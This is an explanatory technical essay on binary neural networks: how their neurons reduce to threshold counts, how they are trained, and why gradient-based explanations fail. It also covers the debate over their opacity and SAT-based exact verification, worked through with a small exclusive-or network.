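# Why binary neural networks are hard to explain and verify

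## How a binary neural network computes, and what it means to explain or verify one

In a binary neural network, the weights and hidden activations take only the values −1 and +1. Each therefore needs one bit, rather than the 16 or 32 bits used in an ordinary network, and logic operations replace most of the multiplication of weights by activations. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) gave the design its standard form. Its binary networks misclassified 10.15 to 11.40 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, against 7.62 to 11.68 per cent for the unbinarised networks in the same comparison.

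In the same year, *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) distinguished two designs that people still confuse. Binarising only the weights cuts memory by a factor of 32. Binarising each layer's inputs as well turns the arithmetic into bit operations but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, XNOR-Net's best accuracy was 65.5 per cent with only the weights binarised and 51.2 per cent with both binarised. Only the fully binary design makes every hidden neuron an on-off switch, and the disagreement about explaining and verifying these networks is about those switches.

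Tarraf, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models*, argue that abrupt switching makes binary networks opaque and unsuited to the usual tools. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, start from the same discreteness and conclude that binary networks are the ones we can verify exactly. Other researchers still use the usual gradient-based tools, with an artificial gradient where the real one is missing.

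### The binary layer

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a binary network as a chain of blocks, each of which applies a weighted sum, a batch normalisation and a sign activation, in that order. A neuron with n inputs multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products to get its pre-activation. Each product is +1 if the input and weight agree and −1 if they differ, so if p of the n pairs agree, the pre-activation is p − (n − p), or 2p − n.

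So the neuron only has to count the positions where its input and weight agree. *XNOR Neural Engine* (Conti, Schiavone and Benini, 2018) follows the common convention of storing +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0. An exclusive-NOR (XNOR) gate outputs 1 when its two input bits are equal, and an operation called popcount then counts the ones. For the input 1011 and the weights 1001, XNOR gives 1101. Three of the four positions agree, so the pre-activation is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2.

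Popcount saves only about half the hardware at this step. In *FINN*, Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues (2016) built binary networks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic a designer can rewire after manufacture. A 128-bit popcount accumulator took 376 lookup tables, the chip's basic logic cells, against 759 for ordinary signed addition.

Batch normalisation looks at first like an obstacle to all this, because it is real-valued. It shifts and rescales the pre-activation a with constants that training has fixed for each neuron:

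BatchNorm(a) = γ(a − μ)/σ + β

The sign activation then outputs +1 if the result is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. But the neuron never passes on the normalised value, only its sign. For positive γ the result is non-negative exactly when a is at least

τ = μ − βσ/γ

and so the four constants collapse into one threshold, which a designer can compute once, before the network runs. (If γ is negative the inequality turns round, and reversing the signs of the neuron's weights and of its threshold puts it right.) Expressed in agreements, the condition is p ≥ (τ + n)/2. Since p is a whole number, the right-hand side can be rounded up to an integer.

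Suppose the four-input neuron above has γ/σ = 0.5, μ = 1 and β = 0.2. Then τ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and (0.6 + 4)/2 = 2.3, so the neuron outputs +1 when at least three of its four inputs match its weights. The example input has three matches, so the output is +1. Umuroglu and colleagues needed 6 lookup tables for such a comparison, whereas normalisation followed by a sign function took 40 lookup tables, 55 registers and two dedicated multiplier blocks.

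The neuron with the integer threshold gives the same output as the neuron with four real constants on every possible input, so "at least k of these n bits match" is a complete description of it. The threshold is also the source of the trouble with gradients. The output changes from −1 to +1 when the number of matches rises from two to three, but stays the same when it rises from none to two. As a function of the pre-activation, the output has slope zero on both sides of the threshold and an undefined slope at the threshold itself.

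### What usually stays real-valued

Hardly any published binary network is binary throughout. The inputs are the most common exception, because photographs are made of 8-bit pixels. Courbariaux and colleagues split each pixel into its eight bits, run the binary dot product once for each bit position, and add the eight results with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. They consider the extra computation minor, since an image has three colour channels while an inner layer may have 512.

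The output layer is the other exception. A classifier has to compare scores between classes, and a single bit per class would leave most comparisons tied. Umuroglu and colleagues' convolutional network takes in 24-bit pixels and outputs ten 16-bit scores. Jia and Rinard keep real-valued scores, and they found that removing the normalisation in the last layer lowered a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 55.22 to 52.04 per cent. Many XNOR-Net designs go further and leave the first and last layers entirely unbinarised, including their weights, as *Pruning vs XNOR-Net* (2021) describes.

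Some networks also depart from the strict binary design in smaller ways. Jia and Rinard write activations as 0 and 1 rather than −1 and +1, which changes nothing essential, but they also allow some weights to be zero, which removes connections and makes verification easier. Umuroglu and colleagues point out that strict ±1 values include no zero, so a convolution has to pad the border of an image with +1 or −1. "Binary" therefore covers a family of designs, and a result about one of them may depend on which parts its builders did not binarize.

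### Training

Training an ordinary network means computing how the error would change with a small change in each weight, then moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Neither step works directly on a binary network. The sign activation has slope zero almost everywhere, so the exact gradient that reaches the earlier layers is zero, and a weight that can only be −1 or +1 cannot change by a small amount.

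Courbariaux and colleagues solve the second problem by storing a real number, called a latent weight, for each binary weight during training. The forward pass uses only the sign of the latent weight. Training updates the latent weight, and the binary weight flips only when the accumulated updates move the latent weight across zero. For example, three updates of −0.02 take a latent weight from 0.05 to 0.03, 0.01 and then −0.01, so the binary weight stays at +1 for the first two updates and flips on the third. After each update, the training program clips the latent weight to the range from −1 to 1, because it could otherwise grow very large without affecting its sign.

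In place of the missing slope they use a surrogate gradient, an artificial derivative. They choose the clipped straight-through estimator, which on the backward pass takes the derivative of each sign function to be 1 if its input lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The gradient therefore passes through unchanged when the input is near the threshold and is blocked when it is further away. The input is the normalised pre-activation in a layer with batch normalisation, and the weighted sum itself in a network without it. Courbariaux and colleagues report significantly worse performance when they let the gradient through for large inputs as well. This is evidence that the clipped estimator trains networks, but it doesn't establish whether the estimator is a sound guide to anything else about them.

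Training a binary network with latent weights takes much more memory than storing the finished network. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, Bonin (2026) counts 97 bits of training state for each one-bit weight under the standard recipe: a 32-bit latent weight, two 32-bit running averages for the optimiser, and the bit itself. A model with 100 million binary weights therefore occupies 12.5 megabytes when stored but about 1.2 gigabytes during training. Training doesn't require latent weights, however. Bonin replaces them with a buffer of 2 to 8 bits per weight that stores the unused part of each update, and an older optimiser, Bop, averages recent gradients instead. With or without latent weights, the user can discard the training state afterwards, and an engineer then has to explain or verify only a fixed set of signs and thresholds.

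### A network that computes exclusive-or

*From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) works through a trained network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, with no bias and no batch normalisation, so every threshold is zero. Hidden neuron 1 has input weights (−1, +1) and hidden neuron 2 has (+1, −1). Both output weights are −1. A pre-activation of exactly zero counts as positive, so Sign(0) = +1.

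For the input (−1, −1), neuron 1 computes (−1)(−1) + (+1)(−1) = 0 and outputs +1. Neuron 2 computes (+1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 0 and also outputs +1. The output neuron multiplies both by −1, gets a sum of −2, and the prediction is −1. The other three inputs go the same way:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron 1: sum → output | Neuron 2: sum → output | Output sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 → +1 | 0 → +1 | −2 | −1 |
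| (−1, +1) | +2 → +1 | −2 → −1 | 0 | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | −2 → −1 | +2 → +1 | 0 | +1 |
| (+1, +1) | 0 → +1 | 0 → +1 | −2 | −1 |

The network outputs +1 when its two inputs differ and −1 when they are the same, which is the exclusive-or function. Neuron 1 is off only for (+1, −1), neuron 2 is off only for (−1, +1), and the network outputs +1 whenever one of them is off.

Half of the twelve sums in the table are exactly zero, so the convention for ties matters a great deal. If Sign(0) is −1 instead of +1, the same six weights give the predictions +1, −1, −1 and +1, which is the opposite function. Chan and colleagues' general definition of Sign maps zero to −1, but their worked example, like most of the literature, uses +1. An analysis tool that handled ties differently from the deployed hardware would be analysing a different network.

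### What a verifier establishes

Verifying a network means proving that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The usual property is robustness. For an input x₀ that the network assigns to class c and a permitted amount of change ε, a robustness query is the question of whether the network also assigns c to every input within ε of x₀. A negative answer comes with a counterexample, an input x within ε of x₀ for which another class scores higher than c. If the network classified x₀ correctly, the counterexample is an adversarial example.

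The right distance measure depends on the inputs. For pixels, Jia and Rinard use the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of its range at once. That measure is useless for inputs of −1 and +1, because any limit below 2 allows no change and a limit of 2 allows every change. Zhang and colleagues also use the Hamming distance, the number of input bits that differ.

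Every robustness query at Hamming distance 1 fails for the exclusive-or network, because flipping either bit of any input changes the prediction. The network is still correct on all four inputs, since the output of exclusive-or should change when one bit flips. Robustness is desirable only where the correct answer stays the same under a small change. That is usually a reasonable assumption for pixels, but often not for yes-or-no features such as the entries in a medical record.

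A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether a property holds and never returns "unknown". Jia and Rinard call a verifier "exact" if it is both, and use "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete, which give up some answers for speed. The exclusive-or network shows how incompleteness arises. Suppose we want to prove that its output sum never reaches +2. Each hidden neuron can output −1, and a method that considers the neurons one at a time cannot rule out that both do so together, which would give +2. Trying all four inputs shows that the two neurons never both output −1, so the property is true even though the quicker method fails to prove it.

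An attack, meaning a search for adversarial examples, has a different limitation, which is that it settles the query only if it finds one. A failed attack doesn't prove that none exist, because a better search might have succeeded.

Jia and Rinard note that researchers have also checked binary networks for properties other than robustness, such as fairness and equivalence to another network. Zhang and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer about robustness is often too coarse because some adversarial example almost surely exists. They instead count the inputs in the region that receive the wrong class. In the exclusive-or network, the region within Hamming distance 1 of any input contains three points, and two of them get the other class.

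### What counts as an explanation

Verification is about a set of inputs. People who want an explanation usually start by asking why the network gave one particular input its class. At least four different things are called answers to that question.

A saliency map scores each input feature by its supposed influence on the output and, for an image, displays the scores as a picture. Many methods compute the scores from the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. In a binary network the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a map made this way is either blank or based on a surrogate gradient.

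The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In a network, the players are the input features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time. Consider the input (−1, +1) to the exclusive-or network, with hidden features equally likely to be −1 or +1. The expected output starts at 0, stays there when either feature is revealed, and rises to +1 when the other is revealed. Each feature comes last in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The number of orders grows very fast with the number of features, so practical tools such as SHAP tend to estimate the values. The values also depend on what is assumed about hidden features. If features tend to occur together in real data, treating them as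 independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1 gives a different result from following the data.

A prime-implicant explanation is a minimal set of input values that by itself guarantees the decision, meaning that no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. For exclusive-or, the explanation always consists of both inputs, because one input alone doesn't determine the output. Hidden neuron 1 outputs +1 whenever x₁ = −1 or x₂ = +1. On the input (−1, +1), it therefore has two prime-implicant explanations, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, and neither is more correct than the other.

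A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, preferably close to the original, that would have received a different decision. Chan and colleagues start from (−1, −1), which the exclusive-or network classifies as −1, and flip x₂, which changes the prediction to +1. Flipping x₁ instead would also have changed it to +1.

A verifier can check counterfactuals and prime implicants, because each is a claim that is true or false of the network. The nearest counterfactual is the counterexample to a robustness query at that distance. The claim that a set of values guarantees a decision is a robustness query in which those values are fixed and all the others can vary freely. A Shapley value also has an exact definition, but it is an average, and you can't tell from an average what would happen if a given bit changed. In the exclusive-or network, flipping either bit reverses the decision, and the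 Shapley values are ½ and ½. They would be the same for an input to a network that added its two features and halved the sum. Saliency maps make the weakest claim of the four, because the meaning of "influence" depends on the method chosen.

### Where binary networks are in use

Binary networks have always been attractive because they can run on small, fast hardware. In 2016, Umuroglu and colleagues classified 12.3 million handwritten digits a second with 95.8 per cent accuracy, using one FPGA board that drew less than 25 watts. But on the same task, binary networks needed 2 to 11 times as many parameters as ordinary ones to reach equal accuracy.

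Work from 2025 and 2026 stays in that niche. *DBNN* (2026) describes a circuit that sorts the electrical spikes of neurons inside an implantable brain–computer interface, where power and chip area are scarce. *Spatial-Spectral Binarized Neural Network for Panchromatic and Multi-spectral Images Fusion* (2025) applies binarisation to merging panchromatic and multispectral images. *PiC-BNN* (2026) presents a dedicated accelerator chip, and *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) implements digit recognition on a reconfigurable chip. *Pruning Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) lists robotics and medical implants among the fields where power consumption still limits deep learning. Much of this is research hardware, and the literature doesn't make clear how many binary networks are in use, but people could plausibly want a guarantee about how a network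 in an implant behaves.

Most large language models labelled "1-bit" differ from binary neural networks because their activations have many more than two values. The label is used loosely. *1 bit is all we need* (2025) defines it as one-bit precision for "weights and/or activations", while PrismML's *Introduction* to its Bonsai models, one of which fits 27 billion parameters in 3.8 gigabytes, uses it for the weights. *BitPrefill* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods such as PB-LLM, BiLLM and OneBit reach one-bit weights but keep activations at 8 to 16 bits. BitNet b1.58, probably the best-known model of the type, has weights of −1, 0 or +1 and 8-bit activations (Ando and Nakashima, 2026, *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions*).

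The precision of activations is falling. BitNet a4.8 and *LBLLM* (2026) use 4 bits, though LBLLM keeps embeddings and normalisation layers in high precision. *BWTA* (2026) uses only three values. *BWLA* (2026) still calls combining one-bit weights with low-bit activations a demanding challenge, because activations have more extreme outliers than weights. Bonin comes closest to a binary language model, using sign activations in transformers with cores of up to 19 million parameters, but keeps the embeddings, normalisation layers and output head in full precision.

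Claims about fully binary networks therefore should not be applied to these models. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, for instance, the program divides the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) by a scale that depends on the largest of them, rounds the results to integers from −7 to 7, and afterwards scales the sums back to 16-bit numbers. A change to the largest activation can alter all the other integers for that token. A neuron has no fixed count of matching bits at which it switches. One could still write the whole computation as Boolean logic, as one could for any program on a digital computer, but the neurons lack both the short description that makes a binary neuron tractable and the two-valued switch that supposedly makes it opaque.

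## The view that binarisation makes a network opaque

The claim that binarisation makes a network opaque comes mainly from four researchers at Newcastle University, who made it in two papers in 2026. In the first, Tarraf and colleagues argue that a small change to a binary network's inputs or weights can switch its activations abruptly, which makes both gradient-based methods and conventional verifiers hard to apply. In the second, Chan and colleagues add that a binary network's behaviour is "not directly readable from the parameter matrices".

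The worry is practical. Suppose a binary network in a car classifies which areas are drivable, and it gives an unexpected answer. An engineer has to work out which inputs and internal steps led to that answer and whether the fault is systematic or isolated, and a file of +1s and −1s is little help with either task.

### Reading behaviour from the weights

The exclusive-or network illustrates this view. A natural way to read a network's weights is to multiply them along each path from an input to the output and add up the products. For input x₂, the product is (+1)(−1) = −1 through neuron 1 and (−1)(−1) = +1 through neuron 2, so the total is 0. The total for x₁ is also 0. On this reading neither input matters, but flipping either one always reverses the prediction.

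We can see the influence of x₂ only by following which neurons switch. Chan and colleagues trace the change in input from (−1, −1) to (−1, +1). Neuron 1's sum rises but its output stays at +1, while neuron 2's output switches to −1 and the prediction changes. When x₂ flips the same way with x₁ at +1, neuron 2's output stays the same and neuron 1's switches. So which neuron carries the influence of x₂ depends on x₁, and no single entry in the matrices shows this dependence.

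Ordinary networks have this problem too, because they can also compute exclusive-or with paths that cancel. But binarisation does remove a clue that real-valued weights sometimes give. If the inputs are on the same scale, an engineer can guess that a weight of 0.001 matters less to a neuron than a weight of 2. Binary weights all have the same size, so an engineer can't rank them this way.

The abruptness follows from the definition of the neuron. A neuron with 1,001 inputs and a threshold of zero outputs +1 when at least 501 inputs match their weights. If exactly 501 match, flipping one of them moves the output across its whole range, from +1 to −1. Flipping one of the matching weights has the same effect on this neuron, because its output depends only on how many inputs match their weights. If 700 match, 200 of them must flip to change the output. The output is +1 in both cases, so later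 layers receive no information about how close the neuron was to switching. A neuron with a smooth activation would pass on at least some of that information.

A neuron that switches abruptly is therefore also insensitive to many changes in its input. In the trace above, for example, neuron 1's output stays the same when x₂ changes. The definition doesn't determine how often a switch in one neuron changes the network's output, so this has to be measured.

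### Why the gradient is zero

The case against gradients is stronger because it has a proof. *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* (Leblanc and Germain, 2022) describes the geometry that results when the inputs are treated as real numbers, as pixels would be. Each neuron in the first hidden layer tests which side of a hyperplane (a line, in two dimensions) the input lies on. Together, m neurons divide the input space into at most 2ᵐ regions. Within a region, the first-layer outputs don't change, and the later layers receive only those outputs, so the prediction is constant. Several regions can share a prediction, but the network's output can change only at a first-layer hyperplane.

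This leaves the points on the hyperplanes themselves, and a short argument covers all points at once:

1. The network f has only finitely many possible outputs. This is true even with a real-valued last layer, because the last hidden layer has only finitely many patterns of −1 and +1. Let δ be the smallest gap between two different outputs.
2. Suppose f has a derivative at some input x. Then f is continuous at x, so for all inputs close enough to x, the output differs from f(x) by less than δ.
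3. The only possible output that close to f(x) is f(x) itself. So f is constant around x, and its derivative there is zero.

The true gradient is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. The proof holds only if every path from the input to the output passes through a sign activation. It still holds when the first layer has real-valued weights, as long as a sign activation follows that layer, but it fails if a shortcut carries real values around all the sign activations.

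A zero gradient does not show where the next jump is. For example, two neurons with a single input x might compute Sign(x − 0.001) and Sign(x − 1000). At x = 0 both output −1 and have a derivative of zero, but the first would switch if x increased by just over 0.001, while the second would need an increase of about 1000. All higher derivatives are also zero, so a higher-order local approximation would not help.

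Anyone with the weights can still compute the missing information. For a first-layer neuron with n binary weights, pre-activation a and threshold τ, changing every pixel by up to ε moves the sum by at most nε, so the neuron cannot cross its threshold unless ε is at least |a − τ|/n. Finding out which crossings change the final prediction is harder, because that depends on all the later layers.

### How integrated gradients fail

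Some attribution methods avoid relying on the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients, a widely used one, starts at a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, and averages the gradient along the way. Feature i receives the score

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The method is appealing because its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), and so account for the whole change in output. For a smooth function, this follows from the chain rule. Adding the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ over all features gives the rate at which f changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

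We can apply the method to the exclusive-or network, with (−1, −1) as the baseline and (−1, +1) as the input. For real-valued inputs, neuron 1's sum is x₂ − x₁ and neuron 2's is x₁ − x₂, so both neurons have their threshold on the line x₁ = x₂. On this line, both sums are zero, both neurons output +1, and the prediction is −1. Everywhere else, exactly one neuron outputs −1, and the prediction is +1.

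The path runs through the points (−1, −1 + 2t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The output is −1 at t = 0 and +1 at every later point. The gradient is zero for all t above 0. It is undefined at t = 0, but a single point does not affect the integral. Feature x₁ did not change, so its score is 0. Feature x₂ changed by 2, so its score is 2 × 0 = 0. The scores sum to 0, but the output changed by 2.

The same failure occurs when the baseline isn't on a tie and the jump comes later in the path. If a single neuron computes Sign(x − 0.3) and x moves from −1 to +1, the jump comes at t = 0.65. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so the integral is again 0, although the output again changes by 2. The derivation above requires f to be continuous along the path, but a binary network's output changes only at jumps.

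Integrated gradients therefore assigns zero to every feature of a binary network, for any input and baseline, if the integral exists. Sometimes it does not. For example, the path from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1) runs along the line x₁ = x₂, and the exclusive-or network has no gradient at any point on that line. Averaging the gradient over more points does not help, because each additional point contributes another zero. A program that replaces the true gradient with a surrogate will usually return nonzero scores, but the derivation no longer guarantees that they add up to the change in output.

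All of this counts against methods that differentiate the network. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input, don't need a gradient in their general form. For example, the two Shapley values of ½ for the exclusive-or input (−1, +1) correctly add up to the rise in the expected output. Tarraf and colleagues also criticise such tools for giving after-the-fact approximations driven by correlation. That may well be fair, but it applies to SHAP and LIME on any network, so it is no evidence that binarisation in particular makes a network opaque.

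### What the cited papers support

Tarraf and colleagues claim that abrupt switching defeats gradients and conventional verifiers, but the 2021 paper they cite, by Zhang and colleagues, makes a different argument. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network with low-precision numbers has a discrete set of states, while most verifiers assume continuous ones. They also cite earlier findings that reducing a network's precision may not preserve its properties. A verifier designed for real-valued networks can therefore pass properties that fail and reject properties that hold.

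One neuron is enough to show both errors that can result from verifying a network before binarising it. With real weights 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, a threshold of zero, and inputs of −1 or +1, the neuron outputs +1 whenever x₁ = +1, because the other two inputs can subtract at most 0.2 from 0.9. Binarisation turns all three weights into +1, so the input (+1, −1, −1) gives a sum of −1 and the property no longer holds. A second property, that the output is +1 whenever x₂ and x₃ are both +1, is false for the real weights, since x₁ = −1 gives a sum of −0.7, but true for the binary ones.

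Treating the inputs as real numbers can also cause problems. A verifier that does this for exclusive-or could report that (−1, −0.5) gets a different class from (−1, −1), although the first input cannot occur if each feature is either −1 or +1.

The 2021 paper supports the statement that conventional verifiers are hard to apply, if "conventional" means built for real-valued networks, but it attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between two kinds of arithmetic. Its introduction doesn't mention abrupt activations or the failure of gradients, and it uses "blackbox nature" to describe deep networks in general. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-precision networks need specialised verifiers, and then build one for binary networks. The other half of the claim doesn't really need the citation, since abruptness and the zero gradient both follow from the definition of the sign activation.

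The citation for opacity itself is harder to defend. Tarraf and colleagues describe the internal computations of a binary network as largely inaccessible, and Chan and colleagues say that one cannot read its behaviour from the matrices. Both cite Leblanc and Germain, who write that people generally perceive neural networks as opaque black boxes. That remark is about neural networks as a whole, and Leblanc and Germain offer binary activations as part of the remedy. They consider a step function easier to interpret than the usual smooth or piecewise-linear activations because it expresses a threshold, like a test in a decision tree. Their abstract presents networks with binary activations as interpretable predictors for tabular data.

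Leblanc and Germain do support the argument about gradients. They note the zero derivative and add that the straight-through estimator and its refinements are convenient but lack a solid theoretical basis.

Leblanc and Germain's optimism doesn't extend to every binary network either. The networks they build have real-valued weights and are very small: one that predicts house prices has five hidden neurons and uses three of the eight features. They judge interpretability by whether a non-expert can understand the decision process from the predictor alone, and they favour networks with few features, few neurons, few layers and many zero weights. A strict binary network cannot have zero weights, so in a fully connected layer every neuron is connected to every input. In the largest digit classifiers that Zhang and colleagues analysed, each first-layer neuron takes 784 pixels as input. Such a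 network is hard to interpret by Leblanc and Germain's criteria, as Tarraf and colleagues wanted to conclude, but mostly because it is large and dense. A real-valued network with the same connections would also be hard to interpret by these criteria.

Proponents of this view have also weakened its claim about verification. In their introduction, Tarraf and colleagues criticise two verification techniques by name, the solver-based method of Reluplex and a convex relaxation, both of which Zhang and colleagues list among the tools for real-valued networks. Tarraf and colleagues also grant there that the discrete structure of binary networks is convenient for rigorous analysis. Chan and colleagues, who model the network as a Petri net, accept that dedicated verifiers for binary networks are better than their own method at checking input-output properties at scale. They still object that a verifier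 treats the network as one block of constraints, so it can establish that flipping x₂ changes the prediction without showing that the change went through neuron 2.

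## The view that binary networks are easier to analyse because they are Boolean functions

A binary network whose inputs are also binary is a Boolean function, which maps a list of true-or-false values to a decision. Dedicated verifiers for binary networks use this fact. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) translates a binary network into an exactly equivalent Boolean formula, and *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a similar translation, developed independently. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then settle a question about every input at once. The solver doesn't use the gradient, so it works even though the gradient is zero.

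A network can have finitely many possible inputs and still be hard to analyse. One with 784 binary pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, roughly 10²³⁶, and a network in 32-bit floating point also has only finitely many. Binary networks are no easier than ordinary networks with piecewise-linear activations in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input to a binary network triggers a given undesired behaviour is NP-complete, as it is for those ordinary networks, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. A binary neuron can act as an "or" of its inputs, so a binary network can reproduce any formula given to a SAT solver, including the hard ones. The case for binary networks therefore depends on a narrower claim, that their translation into a Boolean formula is exact and short.

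### From a neuron to a logical condition

Recall that a neuron with n inputs and positive γ outputs +1 when at least (τ + n)/2 of them match their weights, where the threshold τ already includes batch normalisation. To turn this into logic, we read +1 as true and −1 as false. An input with weight +1 matches when it is true, and an input with weight −1 matches when it is false. So let lⱼ stand for xⱼ if the weight is +1 and for "not xⱼ", written ¬xⱼ, if the weight is −1. The neuron's output y then satisfies

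y ⇔ at least k of l₁, …, lₙ are true, where k = (τ + n)/2, rounded up

This is a cardinality constraint tied to the truth of another variable. Specialists call it a reified cardinality constraint.

Narodytska and colleagues work through a neuron with weights +1 and −1, a bias of −0.5, and γ = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and β = 0.1. The threshold τ is −0.1 − 0.2/0.12, or about −1.77, and moving the bias to the other side of the inequality raises it to −1.27. Then (−1.27 + 2)/2 = 0.37, which rounds up to k = 1, so the neuron computes "x₁ or not x₂". This Boolean function replaces the five real parameters exactly, because the weighted sum of the two inputs can only be −2, 0 or 2, and every threshold above −2 and up to 0 separates these values in the same way.

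If γ is negative, the neuron instead outputs +1 when at most K of the literals lⱼ are true, where K is (τ + n)/2 rounded down, or equivalently when at least n − K of them are false. Jia and Rinard reverse the inequality in their derivation. Narodytska and colleagues round down but don't reverse it, so their formula describes a different neuron. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, but even an exact proof doesn't verify the actual network if the translation is wrong, so it makes sense to compare the formula with the running network on some sample inputs.

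### The exclusive-or network as a formula

Every neuron in the exclusive-or network has two inputs and a threshold of zero, so k = 1 throughout. With y₁ and y₂ for the hidden neurons and o for the output, the whole network is

- y₁ ⇔ (¬x₁ or x₂)
- y₂ ⇔ (x₁ or ¬x₂)
- o ⇔ (¬y₁ or ¬y₂)

Most SAT solvers take a list of clauses, each an "or" of literals, and look for values that satisfy every clause. The first line becomes three clauses: (¬y₁ or ¬x₁ or x₂), (y₁ or x₁) and (y₁ or ¬x₂). The other two lines also become three clauses each, for a total of nine.

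To verify a property, we add clauses for the permitted inputs and for the negation of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the clauses, they are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds for every permitted input.

To check whether the prediction for (−1, −1) stays at −1 when x₂ changes, we fix x₁ as false, leave x₂ free, and add the negated property, that o is true. The clause (y₁ or x₁) now forces y₁ to be true. With o and y₁ both true, the third line forces y₂ to be false, and the clause (y₂ or x₂) then forces x₂ to be true. The remaining clauses hold, so the solver returns x₁ = false and x₂ = true, which is the counterexample (−1, +1). It also returns y₁ = true and y₂ = false. Comparing these values with the network's values at (−1, −1) shows that the change went through neuron 2, which partly answers Chan and colleagues' objection.

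The earlier claim that the output sum never reaches +2 is an example of a property that holds. To prove it, the solver starts from its negation, which is that y₁ and y₂ are both false. If y₁ is false, (y₁ or x₁) forces x₁ to be true, but if y₂ is false, (y₂ or ¬x₁) forces x₁ to be false. This contradiction proves the claim. The method that analysed one neuron at a time failed here because it discarded the fact that both neurons read the same x₁.

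The solver never had to guess in either example. In larger networks it has to guess a value and follow the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. How much it can infer between guesses matters a great deal. In the lecture slides *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, Narodytska says that reified constraints block inference. For example, if a neuron needs 50 of its 100 inputs to match, the solver must settle at least 50 inputs before it can infer the neuron's output. While the output is undecided, the solver can't use the constraint to infer the other inputs either.

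### Turning a count into clauses

The exclusive-or network was easy to write as clauses because "at least one" is an "or". For larger k, the direct way to require that at least k of n literals are true is to write one clause for each group of n − k + 1 literals, requiring at least one literal in the group to be true. With n = 100 and k = 50, that takes about 10²⁹ clauses.

Both Narodytska and colleagues and later verifiers avoid this with a sequential counter, which adds up the literals one at a time. It introduces extra variables r(i, j), each meaning "at least j of the first i literals are true". That can happen in two ways: either the first i − 1 literals already included j true ones, or they included at least j − 1 and the next one is also true. So

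r(i, j) ⇔ r(i − 1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1))

and the neuron's output is r(n, k). Consider the four-input neuron with weights 1001 that needs three matches. Its literals are x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃ and x₄. The input 1011 makes them true, true, false and true, so the running count is 1, 2, 2, 3, and r(4, 3) is true.

Each extra variable needs about four clauses, so a constraint with n literals and a bound of b requires on the order of n × b clauses, or about 20,000 when n is 100 and b is 50. Jia and Rinard point to another encoding, cardinality networks, whose size grows only as n log² b. Their own solver keeps each constraint whole and updates a running count of its true and false literals, so it doesn't rely on either encoding.

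### The first two encodings

Narodytska and colleagues tested their encoding on networks with four hidden layers, one of 200 neurons and three of 100. The networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, rotated digits, and digits on photographic backgrounds, with accuracies of 95.7, 71 and 70 per cent respectively. For each dataset, the researchers took 200 correctly classified images and allowed every pixel to change by up to ε = 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. The average formula had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the solver had 300 seconds per image.

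At ε = 1, the solver settled 180, 179 and 191 images in the three collections, out of 200 in each. An integer-programming solver, given the same networks as linear inequalities over whole numbers, settled 130, 125 and 143. The researchers also tried splitting the formula after the first block. In this version, the solver picks a pattern of first-block outputs and checks whether the rest of the network could misclassify it. If not, it finds the part of the pattern that rules out misclassification and excludes every other pattern that shares that part. Splitting the formula was faster on average but settled fewer of the plain digits.

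Finding adversarial examples was much easier than proving that there were none. On the plain digits, the number of settled images rose from 180 to 191 as ε grew to 5, presumably because counterexamples became common. On the photographic backgrounds, the number settled fell from 191 to 104, and the number proved robust fell from 138 to 3.

Even the proofs cover quite mild changes. The networks first turn each grey pixel into a single bit by comparing it with a threshold, so a change of one grey level (ε = 1) can flip a bit only if the pixel is within one level of its threshold. The encoding is exact, but all the other pixels are constants in the formula, so the solver has far fewer than 784 bits to search over.

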